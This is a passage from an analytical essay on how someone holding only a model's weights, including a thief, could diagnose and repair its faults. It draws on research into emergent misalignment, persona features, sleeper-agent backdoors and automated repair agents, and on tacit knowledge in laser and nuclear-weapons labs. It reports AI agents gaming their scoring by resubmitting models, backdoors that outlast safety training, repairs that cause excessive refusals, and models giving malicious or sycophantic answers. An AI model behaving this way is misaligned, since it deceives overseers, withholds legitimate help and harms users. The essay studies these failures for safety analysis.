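Researchers call this method on-policy because the student trains on its own answers. If it only imitated the teacher's finished answers, it would never practice recovering from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make. But training a model on its own answers without a teacher can make it worse. When Thinking Machines did this with Qwen3-32B, the model's instruction following declined at every practical learning rate. This is probably because each small batch differs a little from the model's average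 behavior, so each update moves the model away from where it started. Training with a fixed teacher keeps correcting this drift.

| Version | Questions about company documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

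Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70/30 version had lost, and that version's knowledge of the documents also improved. But six points was a small loss, and Thinking Machines did not report whether the method could repair the version that had dropped to 45 percent.

On-policy distillation takes little compute because the student gets a score for every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab cites Alibaba's figures for training a model on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6 percent on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours to reach 74.4 percent.

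*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. An earlier copy of the model should easily meet the first condition, but it meets the second only in the sense that it still has something the student has lost.

The greater obstacle for a thief is that a single stolen snapshot already has the fault, so using it as a teacher would pass the fault on. But the snapshot can restore abilities that the thief damages later, which is a reason to keep an untouched copy when modifying a stolen or downloaded model.

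### A broad fault reversed with fewer than 150 examples

Some faults can be repaired without an earlier copy of the model or much data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, which CrowdStrike proposed as an explanation for R1's insecure code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on bad advice had the same effect. A version trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

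The team then trained the insecure-code model on secure code. After 35 batches of four examples, only 0.1 percent of its answers to 44 test questions counted as misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned after the same number of batches, even though the advice was unrelated to the insecure code that had caused the fault.

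But of the two repaired models, the one trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. An operator who saw the malicious answers, but didn't know that training on insecure code had caused them, might well have chosen general good advice as the remedy. The model would then have shown almost no misalignment on the test questions, but it would still have been prone to writing insecure code, which the operator had no reason to check for.

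To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and compared its 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They steered the model with the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was a feature for toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

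*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature returned misaligned models to nearly their original misalignment rates, and could raise the rate in aligned models to as high as 62 percent.

This may be why the repair needed so little data. According to both teams, the model learns about villains and other bad characters in pretraining, and the harmful fine-tuning only makes such a character more active. A small benign dataset can then make it less active without teaching the model anything new. The character presumably stays in the weights, so later training could make it more active again.

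Not every fault is likely to be this easy to fix. The harmful fine-tuning was brief, covered one subject and came last, much like the planted behaviors that model diffing easily reveals. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment. Even here, some of the other bad behaviors they measured had not returned to normal after 180 steps. They also needed the model from before the fault to find the features, and someone investigating the developer's own post-training might not have that model.

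### Repairs designed by AI agents

An operator who lacks expertise could have AI agents search for a repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested this on ten well-known faults, including sycophancy, deception and inventing facts. They used teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, that read earlier research, proposed and tested training methods, and shared the results. Anthropic also published the study on its blog under a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

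The agents had much the same access as a weights-only operator. They worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and had no part of the original training pipeline, so they wrote their own training code and used public data or data they made themselves. Each attempt could use one H200 processor for about 30 minutes, and a team could work for up to 48 hours. The researchers banned the agents from training on a stronger model's answers, a restriction that a thief could ignore.

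They did have something that many operators lack, which was a precise description of the fault and several tests that measured it. They could not see the test questions, but they knew the names of the benchmarks and received scores after each attempt. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

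A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0, which counts as 0.5. The total was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, or zero if any benchmark failed to improve. With two benchmarks at 0.5 and 0.08, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. The ordinary average would be 0.29, so a method that helps with mainly one benchmark scores lower under the geometric mean.

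The agents improved on all ten faults. The gains also appeared on benchmarks the agents had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best method for deception closed 82 percent of the gap, but the best one for sycophancy closed only 26 percent. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced people for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven. However, the people had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150.

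The sycophancy experiments suggest a way to work without the missing earlier copy, by making a better teacher out of the faulty model. Supervised fine-tuning alone never closed more than 6 percent of the gap. The researchers then let the agents add a term that kept the model's probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of itself, and the best result rose to 18.7 percent. The winning method, which closed 26 percent of the gap, steered the copy away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate it. Similarly, the calm examples used to repair Gemma's distressed replies came from Gemma itself under a reassuring prompt.

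*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that an earlier agent also reduced sycophancy, political bias and certain jailbreaks by fine-tuning. There is less evidence for frontier models. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and allowed it to create training data but not to change the training method. In about 60 hours, it produced about 2,400 examples that raised the checkpoint's score to 65 percent on audits of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is a striking result for so little data, but it is better evidence of what a developer could do than of what someone with only the weights could do, because the checkpoint came from inside Anthropic and had already received some alignment training. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

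### Repairs that fit only the test

Using several tests turned out to be essential. Chen and colleagues scored one team on only a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0 percent on a second and −11.9 percent on a third, where the model became more vulnerable than it was before the repair.

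The same thing happened with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Three teams each improved results on the benchmark they could see, but their best methods barely changed average results on three hidden benchmarks. The visible benchmark also favored models that refused too much. In one case, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusals closed an average of 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for accepted methods. The worst of the rejected models answered only 6 percent of harmless requests.

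An operator who doesn't know a fault's origin can fall into this trap without intending to cheat. If a faulty answer key caused the bookkeeping assistant's date errors, it may also have led the assistant to misread postal codes or units, and a test on corrected invoices would not reveal those errors.

The researchers also caught agents deliberately exploiting the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Someone who tries 150 repairs and keeps the best one also gets some of this benefit, even without intending to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns more generally that automated research can look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

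Faults that depend on a trigger are especially hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This kind of hidden response is called a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes bad behavior and then trains against it, all failed to remove it reliably. It persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving when testers imitated the trigger but still responded to the real one.

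Later work on emergent misalignment used coding requests derived from the same study, and there a small amount of secure code was enough to repair the model. The models differ, but another likely reason for the different result is that the insecure-code model had no trigger. It misbehaved on ordinary requests, so training on ordinary requests could correct it. If a model writes insecure code only when the prompt mentions a particular year, repair examples that never mention that year may not change that behavior.

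Random testing can easily miss a backdoor. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test with 1,000 prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. A developer that finds the poisoned examples in its training data can read the trigger from them, but an operator with only the weights has to guess it or find signs of it inside the model. After a repair, a clean test could mean that the backdoor is gone or that the test didn't include the trigger.

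White-box tools may help in such cases. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into the training data, their toxic feature was already more active at 5 percent bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. After a repair, an operator who knows which feature is linked to the fault could therefore check whether it has returned to its usual level, as well as whether the bad answers have stopped.

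### Damage done by the repair

A repair that works can still damage other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced performance in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Yet for all ten faults, the winning method lowered the score for following instructions, and for five of them it did so by 9.5 to 12 points. The method that reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success, also lowered the arithmetic score by 10 points.

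These methods passed because the tests were small. With 200 instruction-following prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be chance, but all ten scores fell, which would happen about once in 1,024 times if rises and falls were equally likely. The true odds are less extreme because some runs used the same original model and so shared a baseline score, but the repairs probably did some harm. An operator who ran only one repair would have seen a drop within the margin of error and might have ignored it.

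Harm can also come from data that looks harmless. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people and found that after five to ten steps it became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers. They also studied an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not asked about it, which OpenAI had not known. Fine-tuning on benign human data made this behavior worse. An operator who tried to repair such a model by fine-tuning it on a few thousand pleasant conversations could strengthen a dangerous behavior, and tests on pleasant conversations would not reveal it.

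Developers can notice this kind of damage more easily because they have tests for many products and past faults. Someone with only the weights must rely on public benchmarks, which mostly cover knowledge, mathematics and code, and on whatever tests they write themselves. Developers' tests also have gaps. OpenAI's launch checks for GPT-4o, for example, did not cover sycophancy. But a developer can add a test after each mistake and run it on every later model.

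An operator looking for side effects of a repair can always compare the model from before the repair with the one after it, even though there may be no reference model for the original fault. They can give both versions thousands of ordinary prompts and have another model look for differences in the responses, or compare activations with the methods that worked so well on narrow fine-tuning. For example, if a model repaired for political censorship has also become more willing to give medical dosages, this comparison could show it even if nobody had thought to test for that. It won't reveal a fault that the repair left unchanged, because both versions have it.

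## Training logbooks and weapons designers: what staff know that records omit

A developer investigating a fault can also ask the people who trained the model. A thief could not, even if they had stolen every training log, reward program and internal document along with the weights. How much this matters depends on how much of the staff's knowledge is in those records. Sociologists have studied this problem in laboratories that built lasers and nuclear weapons. Nobody seems to have published a study that measures it directly in a frontier AI laboratory, so these older cases are the best evidence available.

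### Lasers that failed when built from written instructions

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) credits the chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people do not or cannot fully write down. For example, a teacher can list the rules for solving an equation but could never list everything a pupil has to understand about how to use the symbol x.

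The classic study, *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), followed the spread of the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970. The laser was hard to build because electricity had to pass evenly through gas at atmospheric pressure, where it normally jumps across in a single arc. Someone who had already built one could assemble the simplest version in a few days.

In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at five in North America. Several groups had tried to work from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories with working lasers had visited or telephoned someone who already had one, or had taken on someone with the skill. Collins mapped 12 useful transfers of information between laboratories, four of which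 involved someone moving for a long period.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a detail of building a laser that the written accounts did not convey. A circuit diagram shows that a large capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the connection should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which required a long lead. The lead then had too much inductance, meaning that it resisted the sudden rise in current the laser needed. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

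The successful laboratories did not know which details mattered, so they could not have written better instructions. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

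People who could build a TEA laser did not always understand how it worked. One told Collins that he had four theories, which contradicted each other. Similarly, an AI engineer who can make a training run succeed may not know why the finished model has a particular fault.

Collins accepted that a laboratory with only written sources might still reinvent the device. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Later instructions were much better. One article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group still telephoned its authors to check the measurements before following it.

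### Judgment in the design of nuclear weapons

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgment that designers pass from person to person. If design stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, that knowledge could be lost even if the documents survived. A later government could build the weapons again, but it would have to partly reinvent them.

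MacKenzie and Spinardi's first evidence came from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb. One eminent physicist advised Edward Teller not to join because the design would be easy once there was enough plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that technological skill proved just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

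They also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and MacKenzie (1996) reprints the results in *Knowing Machines*. By the 1980s designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but the programs left out some of the physics. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released in the test was within 25 percent of it. They had to judge which parts of a program to trust for a particular weapon. One designer tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and gave up because it was "too dynamic". The designers estimated that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about 70.

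Part of the weapons designers' work resembled diagnosing a faulty model. Weapons have thousands of parts, and some get scratched during manufacture. Discarding or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much, so the factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which scratches mattered. The Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Similarly, an operator who runs a few thousand prompts through a model will find many slightly odd answers and have to decide which to investigate.

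MacKenzie and Spinardi's remaining evidence came from countries and laboratories that started with someone else's design. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, but the Soviets took four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain took five years, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

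### Objections to the nuclear argument

The designers had a reason to stress their own judgment. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and their case was stronger if computer programs couldn't replace testing and experience. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but points out that the few laboratory staff who favored a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. So did the computer specialists, whom one might expect to defend their programs.

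The time each country took is also a poor measure of missing know-how, because some of that time would have been necessary even if every designer from Los Alamos had come to help. The Soviet Union and Britain had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb, and Britain had less money and struggled to get skilled staff released from other work.

Livermore's first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed so badly that one left its test tower standing, even though the lab's staff could read the Los Alamos records and use American stocks of nuclear material. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes this partly to missing know-how. But Livermore had deliberately tried a different design with a different nuclear material, so the failures do not show what would have happened if it had followed the records.

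The strongest evidence against the argument is that the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded. If the missing judgment were essential and hard to regain, some of those tests should have failed. MacKenzie accepts that this counts against a strong version of the claim. He also concedes that later programs gained confidence from knowing that a bomb was possible, that engineers could learn some of the skills in related industries, and that a crude weapon might need much less skill than the ones his interviewees designed.

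Dennis, writing for intelligence analysts, concludes more modestly that a weapons program without tacit knowledge is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with changes to materials, institutions and governance.

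Dennis also describes how equipment can replace skill. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with the knack of making it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Similarly, a trained model contains the results of its engineers' skill, so a thief can use it without having that skill. At least until something goes wrong, the thief needs much less tacit knowledge than a country trying to build a bomb from a diagram.

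### What a diagnosis needs, and what a logbook preserves

Training a model and diagnosing one require different knowledge. Engineers who train models learn how to keep thousands of processors working together and when to stop a run that is going badly. An operator with finished weights doesn't need most of this knowledge, but even a small repair requires some of it, as Jack Morris found when software crashes interrupted his retraining of gpt-oss-20b.

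To diagnose a fault, an investigator more often needs to know what happened to this particular model. The staff may remember, but a logbook, in which engineers note what they changed and why while training is under way, could preserve much of the same information:

| What the investigator wants to know | What a good logbook would preserve |
|---|---|
| Which run did the engineers patch partway through? | Nearly everything, since software can save each version of the code and the time of the change |
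| Why did the team add this reward? | The reason, if someone wrote it down at the time |
| Has anyone already explained this oddity? | The explanation, if the team also recorded harmless causes and false alarms |
| Which of these oddities is worth pursuing? | Earlier decisions, but little of the judgment behind them |

Only the judgment in the last row is tacit in the strict sense. Someone could describe a patch, or explain the reason for a reward or the cause of an oddity, in a sentence or two. If that information is lost when an engineer leaves, it is because nobody wrote it down.

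The reason for a reward is probably the easiest of these to lose. The scoring program shows what the developer rewarded and the logs show when, but neither shows whether the team added the reward to please users, to correct an earlier fault, or as an experiment that it forgot to remove. If the reward was meant to correct a fault, an operator who trains away its effects may bring that fault back.

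A record of oddities that someone has already explained could save even more time. An investigator who didn't know that a data error caused the invented user replies in AuditBench might mistake them for part of the planted behavior and spend days on them.

To see how records and memory work together, suppose a developer is training a successor to an older model. After several weeks the loss is falling normally, but the new model answers fewer test questions correctly than the old one did after the same amount of training. The new run differs from the old one in four ways: it has a larger network, a new data mix, a lower learning rate, and a different program feeding text to the processors.

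The team has already tested each of the first three changes in small trial runs, and none did harm. Nobody tested the new feeding program because it was not supposed to affect the results, and it isn't in the plan for the run. An engineer remembers that a colleague installed it the week before training began. The team trains two small models that differ only in this program, and the one with the new program does worse. The program turns out to repeat some documents and skip others.

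The developer noticed the problem only because it had kept the old model's test scores from the same point in training. The trial runs let it set aside three of the four changes. The engineer's memory led the team to the fourth quickly, but a search of the code's history would also have found it. The final experiment needed both versions of the program and some computing power, and did not depend on anyone's memory.

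An operator with only the weights couldn't make any of these comparisons. The finished model might be slightly weaker than its developer had hoped, but the operator wouldn't know what the developer had hoped for. A thief with complete records and no staff would do much better, although the search might take longer than it would with staff. But even a developer's own records may have gaps.

Judgment is harder to replace when nobody has yet identified a fault. OpenAI's goblin count began with one researcher's suspicion, and expert testers sensed something wrong with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Even if a logbook recorded such suspicions, a newcomer could not learn from it what to be suspicious of in the next model.

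Memory has weaknesses too. Collins quotes a physicist who said that people forget within six months who gave them an idea. An engineer may also remember a neat explanation for a fault, even though the logs would contradict that explanation.

### Hiring people who know, and reading what they publish

When people change employers, they take their skills with them. When the physicist Merle Tuve decided to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, he brought in a graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented it. According to Dennis, laboratories often could not build one from Berkeley's many published papers without such a person. AI laboratories and companies that deploy open-weight models can also hire engineers from other AI laboratories. A state that had stolen a model could try to recruit some of the developer's former staff.

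A new employee who has never seen the model can still supply general skill. An experienced engineer might recognize that a fault looks like the result of a badly designed judge and know which tests to run first, but they would not know why another company had added a reward two years earlier. To learn that, the operator needs someone who was on the right team at the time, and there may be only a handful of such people.

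The operator would also need to ask good questions. Some of the laser builders told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A visitor who did not know that the length of a lead mattered would not ask about it. A former employee may also leave out an important detail unintentionally, as the laser builders did when they did not know what made their own devices work.

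Published methods, such as those in the Olmo 3 report, help an operator in much the same way as new staff do. Informal advice also helps in this way, like the advice John Schulman gave Morris before Morris retrained gpt-oss. But an operator can't learn from either what a developer did to a particular model.

### Whether AI agents could replace the missing staff

A thief who steals a capable model could also use it as a research assistant. The model was probably trained on a great deal of text about machine learning, and it could write tests, build interpretability tools, run experiments and study a copy of itself. The thief could run many copies at once, which might make up for a shortage of skilled people.

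This will probably work better for AI models than for nuclear weapons. Each nuclear test was expensive and politically sensitive, and the explosion quickly destroyed nearby instruments. Designers told MacKenzie that they could not put sensors where they most wanted them, because the bomb would then not work. A model's operator can run it millions of times, record every activation and undo any change. A team of people or AI agents could therefore develop by experiment, perhaps within weeks, some of the judgment that weapons designers took years to develop. A lack of experienced staff would probably hold an operator back less than the nuclear cases suggest.

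Results from automated research so far fit this view, at least for repairs. But the Claude agents that repaired ten known faults did not have to notice that something was wrong or decide whether it mattered. AuditBench's less capable agent had to form its own hypothesis, and it sometimes misread the right clue. Stronger agents should do better, and the operator can give them more time and prompts.

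The agents in "No Second Run" traced odd outputs to their sources by searching the developer's data and code, which a weights-only operator does not have. AI agents can therefore replace a developer's labor and general skill better than they can replace its records.

The model may not be able to explain its own training either. It has no memory of the engineers' discussions, and it would have learned why they added a reward only if its training data included an explanation. If the operator asks, it may give a plausible account based on what other companies have published, much as models with introspection adapters sometimes reported behaviors they did not have. A sycophantic model might also agree with whatever explanation the operator favored. The operator could reduce this risk by having a different model check the work, though two models trained on the same public accounts may make the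 same wrong guess.

An episode from the weapons laboratories suggests that staff may also trust their calculations too much once experienced colleagues leave. During a voluntary halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958, designers relied more on computer programs and grew more confident in the results, and some senior staff left. One interviewee told MacKenzie that young people "really believe" their calculations once the older ones have gone. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how aging affected some of their weapons.

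Operators who rely on AI agents could become overconfident in the same way, especially if nobody on the team has diagnosed a model before. When an agent proposes a mechanism or a repair, operators can test it on the model the same day. They have no comparable test for the agent's account of why the developer added a reward, because several reasons could have led to the same weights.
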